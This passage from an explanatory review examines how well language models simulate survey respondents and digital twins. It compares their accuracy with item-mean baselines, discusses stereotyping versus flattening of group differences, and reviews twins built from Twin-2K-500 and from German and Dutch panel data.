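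GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% without it, while giving the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. The study had too few people to rule out a benefit of a few percentage points from the transcript. Adding the interviewer's follow-up questions helped GPT-5 guess people's types on the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 personality types. With two guesses per person, its success rate rose from 32.6% to 54.3%. Its success rate at guessing whether people had high or low Big Five scores barely changed, from 60.4% to 61.7%. Without a baseline for those labels, we can't tell whether GPT-5 did better in either case than always choosing the more common label.

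On the seven dilemmas that used a five-point scale, giving GPT-5 the full interview transcript raised exact matches from 28.6% to 30.1%, but lowered the share of predictions within one point of the person's answer from 81.4% to 67.7%. The interviews moved GPT-5's answers away from those of an ordinary respondent, often in the wrong direction or too far.

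## Giving the model only a demographic profile

The personas for most simulated survey respondents list only age, sex, education, country and sometimes politics, which is far less information than an interview or a few hundred words of posts would provide. At best, a model can therefore predict how people with the same profile answer.

Anna's group averaged 3.6 on the income item, while the whole population averaged 2.5 and the model's default answer was 2. Given her profile, the model could stay close to 2, move to about 3.6, or overshoot and answer 5, as if all wealthy business owners strongly opposed redistribution. An answer of 5 would happen to match Anna's own, but it would be wrong for most people like her.

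The average answers of simulated groups can be too close together or too far apart, and the answers within each group can be too uniform or too varied. Some researchers report that models exaggerate the differences between groups, and others that models flatten them. Part of the disagreement comes from measures that mix these two separate kinds of error.

### Predicting individuals from a profile

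*When Synthetic Users Fail* tested four models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The American profiles listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international ones listed country, age group, sex, education and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area. The table shows how often each model matched the respondent's exact answer when it had to pick one option.

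| Predictor | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

The models did a little better when they gave a probability for each option and the most probable one counted as the answer. With this method, Claude Sonnet tied the lookup table on the American questions at 58.9%, but a logistic regression on the same profiles reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, Claude Sonnet reached 27.7%, the best result of any model but 11 points below the lookup table.

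Exact-match scores make the World Values Survey results look worse than they are, because 11 of the 16 questions have ten-point scales, on which a model can be close without matching. The best model missed by 1.83 points on average and the lookup table by 1.74, even though the table predicted each group's most common answer instead of its median. The models were therefore less accurate than the table on both measures, but the gap was much smaller in average error than in exact matches.

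The models did much better on the overall distribution of answers. With probabilities, three of the four models came within a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.02 of the American population's answers. But a simulated population can match the overall distribution even if the wrong groups hold each opinion.

Political party seems to influence the models' answers more than anything else in an American profile. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had 18 models predict people's views on a wide range of policies. The models relied heavily on party, with much less evidence that they used the other characteristics well. Accuracy dropped substantially for less common groups such as Black Republicans, as one would expect if a model infers the answer from party. Changing only the order of the facts in a profile could move the estimate of overall public opinion by ten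 percentage points or more.

### How much the group determines the answer

*When Synthetic Users Fail* measures this reliance on groups with the share of the variance in answers that group membership explains, which statisticians call η² (eta squared):

η² = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups)

η² is 0 if every group has the same average answer, and 1 if the groups differ and everyone within a group answers alike. The paper's stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the human η², so a positive index means that answers depend more on group membership in the simulated population than in the real one.

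The largest differences include confidence in banks, where political views explain about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' answers and up to about 67% in a model's. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups, from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. On whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, political views explain about 10% of the real variance and 60% to 69% of the simulated variance.

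The typical difference was much smaller, with a median index on the American questions between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and the prompt. The median was higher for Claude Sonnet than for the smaller Claude Haiku, so using a more capable model did not reduce the problem.

Sample size may account for some of that median. The human figures come from thousands of people per question, but the simulated ones come from about 100. In a small sample, groups differ by chance even if membership has no effect, and with g groups and n answers the expected η² is then

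(g − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

For seven political groups and 100 answers, that is 6 ÷ 99, or about 6%. Chance can't turn 1.5% into 67%, but a median index of 0.03 to 0.10 is not much larger than the sampling effect. The distortion could be considerably worse for countries, because the World Values Survey sample has only about 91 people per question and the survey covers 63 countries.

### Too little difference between groups

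In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion. They sorted World Values Survey respondents from five countries and three survey waves into 687 groups by country, year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Models then answered four questions for each group, about happiness, left-right politics, religious attendance and trust in other people. On every topic, the models' answers were biased and varied too little, and the direction of the bias changed between topics without a clear pattern. Boelaert and colleagues call this combination "machine bias".

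They measured the distance between two groups by comparing the shares of people who answer at or below each point of the scale. For a scale with K options, and with P and Q as the cumulative shares in the two groups,

distance = [|P₁ − Q₁| + … + |P₍K−1₎ − Q₍K−1₎|] ÷ (K − 1)

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if everyone in one group picks the lowest option and everyone in the other picks the highest. On happiness, the median distance was 0.115 between two real groups and 0.033 between two groups simulated by the open model Mixtral-8x7B.

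In some runs, a group's distance from the model's average answer explained up to 95% of the variation in the model's error across groups. A model that gives nearly the same answer for everyone would produce this result.

Chance also inflates the human figure of 0.115, because the groups have about 39 people on average. Two groups of 39 drawn from the same population, evenly split between two answers, would typically differ by nine percentage points, or 0.09 on this scale. Mixtral's 0.033 comes from token probabilities, which contain no sampling noise, so the real difference between the two figures is smaller than it looks.

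da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, reproduced these results and extended them to newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They split the problem into three scores.

- **Accuracy** is 1 minus the average distance between each simulated group and the matching real one.
- **Adaptability** compares the median distance between simulated groups with the median distance between real groups, dividing the smaller by the larger. Half as much variation as in the survey and twice as much both score 0.5.
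- **Structure** is the rank correlation between the simulated and real distances over all pairs of groups, with negative values counted as 0. It is high if the groups that resemble each other in the survey also resemble each other in the simulation.

The overall fidelity score is the cube root of the three multiplied together, so it is zero if any of them is zero. In the paper's artificial example, three groups have different views, and three simulations all reproduce the overall distribution of answers perfectly.

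| Simulation | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group gets the overall distribution | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences too large, but between the right groups | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Right amount of difference, but two groups swapped | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is the same for all three, even though only the second simulation captures which groups differ most.

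The results for real models cover 164 combinations of model version, question and method of reading the answer. More than half use versions further trained on German or Mexican survey answers. Median accuracy was about 0.83 and median structure about 0.06. Predicting the survey's average distribution for every group would have given an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the question, and only seven of the 164 combinations did better. The high accuracy therefore mostly reflects answers near the overall average, as it would if one predicted the item mean for everyone in a test of individuals.

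Among the models without extra training, 43 of 52 combinations had too little variation between groups. The other nine, all on religious attendance and trust, had too much. Only one of those nine had a structure above 0.1, so the models that reacted strongly to profiles still mostly got the pattern of differences between groups wrong.

Sampling noise also lowers structure, because the survey's own ranking of distances is partly random, but it can't explain all the poor results. On religious attendance, GPT-5.6 Terra had a fidelity score of 0.73. Accuracy and adaptability can't exceed 1, so its structure must have been at least 0.73³, or just over 0.38. The survey data therefore contain a pattern that a model can reproduce, yet several smaller models scored zero on that question. Terra scored between 0.27 and 0.42 on the other three questions.

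A demographic profile can have almost no effect on an older model's predictions. Robbani (2026) found in *Readable, Faithful, Used* that replacing the entire demographic identity in prompts to Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, moved its predicted distributions by less than 2% of their error.

### Moderate answers about retirement

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, found a similar lack of variety among individuals. They used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to simulate French, German and Spanish participants in a European survey of people aged 50 and over. Each profile contained the participant's country, age, sex, employment, income, education and marital status.

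For one question, people rated how likely they were to be working full-time after age 63, from 0 to 100. Real answers formed two clusters, one low and one high, while the simulated answers gathered in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real answers was only 0.08, so the model could barely predict from the profiles who expected to keep working. Adding about 175 of each person's other survey answers raised the correlation to 0.28.

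A middling answer may still be the best guess for one person, but a population made of such guesses contains nobody who is sure of retiring or sure of working, so it can't be used to estimate how many people are sure of either.

The model did not always give the average human answer. Another question was how much a €2,000 deposit would be worth after two years at 10% interest. Nearly all the simulated respondents gave the correct answer, €2,420, while real participants often got it wrong or said they didn't know. The profile did not move the model away from its default of calculating the answer correctly.

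### How groups can look both flattened and stereotyped

A made-up example shows how these findings fit together. Two groups of equal size answer an item on a five-point scale, with averages of 2.1 and 2.9. The gap between the averages is D = 0.8, and the standard deviation within each group is s = 1.2. Each group's average is D/2 from the overall average, so the share of variance that group membership explains is

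(D/2)² ÷ [(D/2)² + s²] = 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 1.44) = 10%

The next table changes the gap and the spread within groups separately.

| | Gap between averages | Standard deviation within groups | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10% |
| Same gap, uniform answers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Double the gap, normal variety | 1.6 | 1.2 | 31% |
| Double the gap, uniform answers | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80% |
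| Half the gap, uniform answers | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% |

In the second row the groups' averages are exactly right, but group membership explains five times as much of the variance as it should, only because people within each group agree too much. In the last row the groups are too similar, but the stereotyping index is positive. From those same answers, a researcher who compared the averages would correctly report that the model flattens group differences, and one who used η² would correctly report that it stereotypes.

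The last row may resemble the results of *AI as Respondent*, in which models with demographic personas rated descriptions of families. Their ratings had a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people, and also differed too little between demographic groups.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) measures uniformity within groups more directly, by counting how many simulated World Values Survey respondents are closer to the centre of their demographic group than the real person was. The share ranged from 55% to 83% across tests, compared with a human baseline of 50%. The simulated people were therefore more typical of their groups than real people were, but even the best predictions from a demographic profile would be too.

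The gap between groups and the spread within them have to be measured separately. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured both for Democrats and Republicans in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three models profiles that included party and ideology and drew one answer per person and item. The figures below come from a survey on climate policy, bank regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each is the simulated value divided by the human one, so 1 would mean the two match.

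| Model | Gap between parties | Standard deviation within parties | Share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.6 |

Qwen and Gemma exaggerated the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about the same amount. Party explained more of the variance in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's because Gemma's simulated Democrats agreed more with one another, as did its simulated Republicans. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the three models, had the widest gap between the parties and the least variation within them.

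For GPT-6.1 Sol, stereotyping in the usual sense accounts for only about half of the problem, and the other half is a lack of disagreement within each party. If party explains 10% of the human variance, as in the made-up example, widening the gap between parties by a factor of 2.23 would alone raise that share to about 36%. Reducing the spread within parties to 0.41 of its real value would alone raise it to about 40%. Together, the two errors raise it to about 77%, close to the 7.6-fold increase in the table.

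In all seven combinations of model and survey that Bang and colleagues tested, the simulated gap between parties was 1.39 to 2.23 times as wide as the human gap. Small samples can't explain this, because the simulated and human samples were the same size. Two separate human samples differed from each other by at most 9%.

### Which differences the models exaggerate

A model can exaggerate the effect of one characteristic and ignore another. Bang and colleagues used profiles that stated the person's party, and they asked political questions. Boelaert and colleagues used profiles that did not mention politics, and one of their questions was about happiness. Few people could name a stereotype about how happy, say, a retired Australian widow with a middling education is. These differences are probably part of the reason the two groups found opposite errors.

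*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) compared group differences across 15 characteristics in two American surveys. The models generally made groups too similar. Differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, mostly remained, but differences in attitudes to government and inequality shrank or reversed. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin. The prompts also included eight of the person's earlier answers, so the results may not apply exactly to prompts that contain only a profile.

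Wang and colleagues also tested where the remaining group differences came from. They kept each person's earlier answers in the prompt but replaced the profile with that of a randomly chosen respondent, so a Democrat's answers might appear with a Republican's profile. Group differences appeared mainly when they sorted the predictions by the profile in the prompt rather than by people's real groups. This suggests that the differences came mainly from the models' response to the profile.

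Researchers often validate simulated respondents by confirming that they reproduce known differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. This check is less reassuring because a model can pass it by responding to the word "Republican" in the prompt, even when the rest of the prompt describes somebody with different views.

### What wider gaps mean for decisions

The stereotyping index can't distinguish wide gaps between groups from uniform answers within them, so *When Synthetic Users Fail* also measured the gaps directly. For each question and characteristic, it calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. A company might use a number like this to decide which customers to target.

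For Claude Sonnet, the median gap between groups was 2.3 times the human one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Across the four models, the median ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 times the human gap on the American questions and from 2.0 to 4.7 times on the World Values Survey. In 28% of the paper's group comparisons on the World Values Survey, Sonnet showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real gap was 10 points or less. For Claude Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was as high as 41%.

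These gaps matter in practice, but they don't clearly show that the models moved the groups' averages apart. In the made-up example, suppose answers are normally distributed and any answer above 2.5 counts as high. Among real people, 37% of one group and 63% of the other would give high answers, a gap of 26 points. If the averages stayed the same and the standard deviation within groups fell to 0.4, the shares would be 16% and 84%, a gap of 68 points. The reduced variation alone would make the gap 2.6 times as wide, slightly more than the typical inflation for Sonnet.

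Small samples also widen the gaps between groups, because the paper again compares about 100 simulated people per question with the full human survey. If seven groups had 14 people each and the true share was 50% in every group, the highest and lowest measured shares would typically be 36 points apart. The effect is weaker if a model's answers are uniform, but some of the false differences between groups are probably noise.

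The most extreme cases hold up against both objections. Asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while simulated ones differed by 74 (95% interval 60 to 86). Uniformity alone could produce that gap only if the standard deviation of the simulated answers were about 18 times smaller than the human one. That is hardly possible when answers are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so the groups' averages must have moved apart. Together with the party gaps that Bang and colleagues found, this is good evidence that models sometimes exaggerate differences between groups.

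The paper also reports how often Sonnet picked the wrong group as the one giving the most high answers, which was in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. A random choice would be wrong half the time for men and women and six times out of seven for the political groups, so these rates are hard to judge without knowing the mix of comparisons. How much a wrong choice matters also depends on how much the groups really differ. If a bank courted the wrong political group because of a simulation, the share of that group with "a great deal" of confidence would be at most 11 percentage points lower than in the right one (13% instead of 24%). The bank would lose more by running separate campaigns for liberals and conservatives, who in reality feel much the same about banks.

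## Giving the model a long record of one person

A digital twin given a long record of one person could in principle capture how that person differs from others with the same demographic profile. Peng and colleagues tested this with twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants.

Each twin's prompt contained its person's answers to over 500 questions, about 128,000 characters in all. More than half of the questions (279) came from 19 personality tests. The others covered demographics (14), cognitive abilities (85), economic preferences (34), classic experiments on errors of judgement (48) and pricing (40).

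The 23 researchers designed 19 new studies in their own areas of social science, on topics such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. They preregistered the studies, which means they published in advance which outcomes they would measure and the basic analysis they would run. They then invited the original participants back, and 1,784 took part, most of them in several studies. Each person's twin answered the same questions. New studies matter because a model's training data may include descriptions of well-known experiments. For example, the twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one.

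The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 over all 164 outcomes, with accuracy based on the average error.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9% | 0.001 |

The full record raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over no information. It beat the demographic facts by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The correlation rose more clearly, and with the full record it was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The twins therefore contained some information about individuals on nearly every outcome, but usually only a little.

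Peng and colleagues use two people with similar demographics to explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. On a seven-point scale for feeling a lack of control, one chooses 2 and the other 4. A demographic persona answers 3 for both, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point on average, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. The twins' answers are both one point too high, and a researcher with some human answers could correct such an error by lowering every prediction by the same amount. On the real outcome behind this example, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

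Errors of this kind were common. The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.352 human standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying roughly ten real people. Many of the errors had a consistent direction. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their humans' answers did. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly, even though their prompts contained the person's own results on cognitive tests.

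Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for political moderates. Any predictor that stays near the average should do better on moderates, because they are usually closer to it.

### How far the record moves the answers

Peng and colleagues treat the underlying model as a prior. To see how much it still influenced the twins' answers, they measured how far those answers were from three other sets of answers, as a share of the answer scale.

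| Full-record twins compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The same model with only demographics | 0.132 |
| The same model with no information | 0.175 |
| The people they represent | 0.252 |

They argue that a good twin's answers should be closer to those of the person it simulates than to the answers the model gives with no context. They conclude that the base model still influences the twins' answers too much and that the twins rely heavily on demographics instead of the rest of the record.

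Even an excellent predictor could fail this test, though. Suppose that the no-context answer equals the human average and that the predictions are well calibrated, with a correlation of r with people's answers. In human standard deviations, the typical distances are then

from the no-context answer: r

from the person: √(1 − r²)

The predictions are closer to the person than to the no-context answers only when r is above √0.5 (about 0.71). A predictor that captured every stable difference in Twin-2K-500 would have a correlation of 0.78, only slightly above that threshold. Its predictions would be at a distance of 0.78 from the no-context answers and 0.62 from the person. A twin can use everything in its record correctly and still be closer to the no-context answers if the record isn't informative enough about the new questions.

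The same formulas suggest that these twins moved too far from the no-context answers. With a correlation of 0.2, well-calibrated predictions would be about five times as far from the people's answers as from the no-context answers, but the twins' predictions were only 1.4 times as far. The record changed the twins' answers by an average of 17.5% of the scale but brought them only 1.4% of the scale closer to the people's answers.

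Some of this movement is random, because Peng and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.7. Some may also be a shift in the average answer that has nothing to do with individuals. Still, the twins do not seem to be simply stuck at their default. Adding the rest of the record to the demographics changed the answers by another 13.2% of the scale, but the error fell by only 0.2%.

### The item mean wins in four datasets

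Ahn and colleagues compared language models with the item-mean baseline on the new studies, the original Twin-2K-500 questions, the American election survey that Argyle and colleagues had simulated with GPT-3, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. Only the first two involve long records.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
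| The new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 170 of the studies | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

Accuracy is comparable only within a row, because its definition differs between datasets. The baseline is more accurate in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points.

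GPT-3 captured more about individuals in the election survey than the models did in any other dataset, but it still lost the comparison. Its average answers missed the human averages by 2 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, which was enough to cancel the benefit. The result rests on four items, and the information was concentrated in two of them. The squared correlation was 21% for ideology and 19% for party identification, but 5% for interest in politics and 0.05% for patriotism.

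Accuracy hardly changes when a model has a little information about individuals, so the accuracy column doesn't show that the models have none. In the new studies, the baseline of predicting the item mean is off by 23.1 points on average. If answers were normally distributed, a well-calibrated predictor with the twins' correlation of 0.21 would be off by √(1 − 0.21²) × 23.1, or 22.6 points. So even correcting the twins' averages and spread would make them only about half a point more accurate than the baseline.

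The baseline's lead therefore comes mainly from the models' errors in the average answer and from the unjustified spread of their predictions. In the new studies, the twins' average answers correlated with people's average answers at 0.77 across items, but the two averages typically differed by 8.6 points out of 100.

### General tendencies and particular opinions

To find out what kind of individual differences the twins miss, Ahn and colleagues used 49 items that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice. They split the stable part of each person's deviations in two.

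Suppose Anna's stable deviations on three items are +2, −1 and +0.5. Their average is +0.5, so she tends to answer half a point higher than other people across these items. This average is her person signal. Subtracting it from each deviation leaves +1.5, −1.5 and 0, her person-by-item signal, which is how she differs from others on each item apart from that general tendency.

The next table shows how large each part is and how much of it two predictors recover. The predictors are the twin's answer and the person's own earlier answer to the same question, which the twins never saw.

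| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Noise | 38.8% | none | none |

Differences on particular questions outweigh general tendencies by about 8.5 to 1. Knowing that Anna generally answers high helps little, because nearly everything stable about her answers depends on the question. A fact in her record can help predict that part only if it relates to the question.

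An earlier answer to the same question recovers no more than 58% of the person-by-item signal because it also contains noise. The signal makes up 54.8 points of the variance and this kind of noise about 37.5, so the signal's share of an earlier answer is 54.8 ÷ 92.3, or 59%, almost exactly what Ahn and colleagues found. A single earlier answer was nearly six times as informative as everything the twin extracted from the record. But a twin is most useful for questions the person has never answered.

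The 10% figure is an average of very different results. The table below separates the items into three sets and gives each value as a percentage of the variance in that set.

| Items | Person-by-item signal | Recovered by the earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Guesses about public support for the same policies | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
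| The other 29 items | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The twins recovered roughly a quarter of the signal in people's own views on policy, and less than 1% on the 29 items unrelated to policy. Those items were noisier, but people's earlier answers still predicted a good deal of the variation in their later ones, so a lack of stable differences between people doesn't explain the twins' failure.

Participants answered the new studies only once, so nobody can measure the noise in those answers directly. Ahn and colleagues assumed that 61.2% of the variance was stable, as in Twin-2K-500, and estimated that the twins recovered 9.0% of the person-by-item signal. If only 40% were stable, the signal would be smaller and the twins would have recovered about 16% of it.

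### What the longer record adds

The twins capture something about individuals, since reassigning their predictions to other people cut the de-meaned R² from 4.44% to almost nothing. That test can't separate the effect of the long record from the effect of the demographics in it, so Ahn and colleagues also compared personas of increasing length, using the same model at a temperature of 0. The last two columns are in percentage points of the variance in deviations. They were calculated separately, so they do not add up to the R².

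| Persona | De-meaned R² | Person-by-item signal recovered | Person signal recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Demographics | 2.19% | 3.11 | 0.00 |
| Summary of the record | 2.50% | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Full record | 4.44% | 4.31 | 1.55 |

The full record doubled the R² obtained with demographics alone, and the sample was large enough to rule out chance. This is good evidence that the twins used information about the person beyond group membership.

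However, more than half of the gain seems to concern people's general tendency to answer high or low. The recovered signal for that tendency (the person signal) rose from zero to 1.55 points. Several hundred answers raised the recovered signal for how people differ on particular questions (the person-by-item signal) by 1.20 points, less than half as much as the 14 demographic facts had.

The size of the gain also depends on the settings. At the model's default temperature, the summary did better than the full record, scoring 3.69% against 3.05%. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long performed about as well as the full record. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) reorganized the records of 100 participants into sections on background, decision-making and preferences. With two small models, this raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3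 points over the raw answers.

On the new studies, two newer models given the full record had a lower de-meaned R² than GPT-4.1, at 2.19% for GPT-5 and 2.81% for Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested other models on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, compared with 71.7% in the original study by Toubia and colleagues. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. None of these tests included the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

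In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with twins from the same dataset. They too found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

### Twins built from an existing German panel

Twin-2K-500 is a purpose-built dataset, but companies and research institutes already hold long records from ordinary surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households since 1984, and their results look much better.

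The researchers used 949 questions from the 2023 wave. Every persona included the answers to 38 demographic questions. They randomly split the other 911 into 728 for building the personas and 183 for testing them. Three open models then answered as 500 participants, with five amounts of information, two ways of presenting it, and with or without reasoning before each answer. The 60 combinations of model and settings produced over two million answers.

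Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, with a correlation across people of 0.502. Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.590, with an accuracy of 76.7%. In both cases, the model was given all the information as a dialogue of questions and answers and reasoned before answering.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also ran Qwen 3 without a persona, using the dialogue format and no reasoning. The table shows how the scores for that version changed as they added information.

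| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65–66% | counted as 0 |
| Demographics | 70.6% | 0.265 |
| Plus a quarter of the other questions | 70.6% | 0.248 |
| Plus half | 73.2% | 0.351 |
| Plus three quarters | 75.4% | 0.434 |
| Plus all 728 | 76.2% | 0.504 |

The correlation nearly doubled between the demographic persona and the full one. A constant guess cannot produce that increase, which is far stronger evidence of individual fidelity than the accuracy figure. A model with no persona already reached about two thirds of a perfect accuracy score, partly because many questions have one very common answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not compare the twins with the most common human answer or the item mean, so it is unclear whether their highest accuracy, 78.8%, is better than a good constant guess.

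Going from demographics to the full record helped most on the questions that the model answered least accurately without a persona. It added 8.6 points of accuracy on the hardest third of questions, but only 2.2 on the easiest third, because accuracy there was already around 90%.

The answers were also about as varied as people's, with an average spread ratio of 0.99 for Qwen. Kinzinger and Hartmann count this as a success, but the ratio is too high for predicting individuals. Well-calibrated predictions would have had a spread ratio about equal to Qwen's correlation, which averaged 0.43 over all its settings. Qwen's twins therefore ranked people fairly well but exaggerated the differences between them.

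### Twins built from an existing Dutch panel

Jia and colleagues set a harder task using the Dutch LISS panel. They based their personas on one-off surveys from before 2023 and took the test questions from the panel's regular 2023 questionnaires, so the model had to predict later answers to different questionnaires.

They added information in steps. After the background facts came a profile of up to 1,500 words, in which GPT-5.4 described the person's values, habits and ways of reasoning on the basis of earlier answers. The last step added the earlier answers most closely related in meaning to the questions at hand. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

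| Information in the prompt | Exact matches | Weighted F1 | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.306 | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.392 | 0.375 |
| Plus a written profile | 52.1% | 0.419 | 0.338 |
| Plus related earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.436 | 0.306 |

Each step improved all three scores. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest exact-match rate of any model, at 53.6%. The gains were largest in the distribution of answers, which a simulation can reproduce without predicting each person's answers correctly.

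The F1 score has a similar weakness. For each answer option, it combines precision (the share of the model's predictions of that option that were correct) and recall (the share of people choosing that option whose answer the model predicted). The weighted version averages these scores according to how many people chose each option. Suppose 60% of people answer yes and 40% no. Always predicting yes gives a weighted F1 of 0.45. Predicting yes for a random 60% of people and no for the rest matches fewer individual answers, 52% instead of 60%, but scores 0.52. So the rise from 0.306 to 0.436 could come partly from more varied answers rather than a better match to each person.

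Jia and colleagues also tested whether the personas fell into the same clusters as the human respondents. They grouped each set by similarity of answers and compared the two groupings, using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Of the 12 combinations of model and persona, 11 scored 0.011 or less, no better than the run with no information. The other scored 0.133. With scores this close to zero, a researcher could not use these personas to look for types of respondent, although clusters can be unstable even in human data.

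### Which scores are comparable

The accuracy percentages in these studies are not comparable because the studies score predictions differently. If someone answers 5 on a five-point scale and the model predicts 4, Peng and colleagues would count the prediction as 75% accurate, while Jia and colleagues would count it as wrong. Kinzinger and Hartmann would also give it 75%, but about half of their questions have unordered options, for which they count only exact matches.

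| | New questions | How the study scores closeness | No information | Long record | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | New studies on many topics | Distance on the scale | 73.4% | 74.8% | 0.197 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann (Qwen 3, no reasoning) | Held back from the same survey | Exact match or distance, depending on the question | 65–66% | 76.2% | 0.504 |
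| Jia and colleagues (GPT-5.4) | Regular questions, asked later | Exact match | 47.8% | 53.1% | not reported |

The gain over no information is somewhat more informative than the level, but a poor default can inflate it.

The correlations for the new studies and the German panel can be compared because both papers compute them across people for one question at a time and average them in the same way. They differ from the correlation across one person's answers, which Zhang and Ma found to be consistently higher than the correlation across people for the same twins.

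That leaves a real difference between 0.197 and 0.504, or 0.590 for the best German twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that their panel contains more information about individuals per question than Twin-2K-500. Their test questions were also easier to infer from the record, because the random split put questions from the same interview in both the record and the test set. They removed near-duplicates, but many of the questions concern related facts about work, income, housing and migration. For example, someone's occupation and working hours make it easier to predict their earnings. Only about 4% of the test questions were about attitudes, values and personality.

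The people in the panel probably also differed more from one another, because it includes large samples of migrants and refugees, and wide differences in circumstances make people easier to rank. With demographics alone, the German twins already had correlations of 0.25 to 0.36, compared with 0.145 in the new studies, so a substantial part of the gap existed without the long record.

The correlation also varied greatly with the kind of question in the interview study by Park and colleagues. It was 0.57 on survey questions with ordered answers, close to the best German result, but only 0.11 in economic games using the same transcripts. A high correlation on facts and familiar opinions is therefore little reason to expect one on a new experiment.

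## Finding the cause and testing remedies

A twin can predict Anna's answers poorly for three reasons. Her record may contain nothing relevant to the new question, the model may fail to use what the record contains, or the model's answers may vary from person to person in ways that have little to do with how those people differ. More than one reason can apply, but each has its own test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
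|---|---|---|
| The record lacks the information | Fit a standard statistical method to the same records | The method can't predict people's deviations either |
| The model fails to use the information | Fit the same method, or rearrange the record without adding facts | The method does much better than the model, or the rearranged record helps |
| The model's variation points the wrong way | Compare the spread of its answers with their correlation with people's answers | The spread is much larger than the correlation justifies |

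### What a regression finds in the records

Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting chance patterns when there are hundreds of predictors. The predictors were the participants' demographics and their numerical answers on personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. For each target item, they fitted the regression to deviations from the item mean among four fifths of the participants, then used it to predict the deviations of the remaining fifth.

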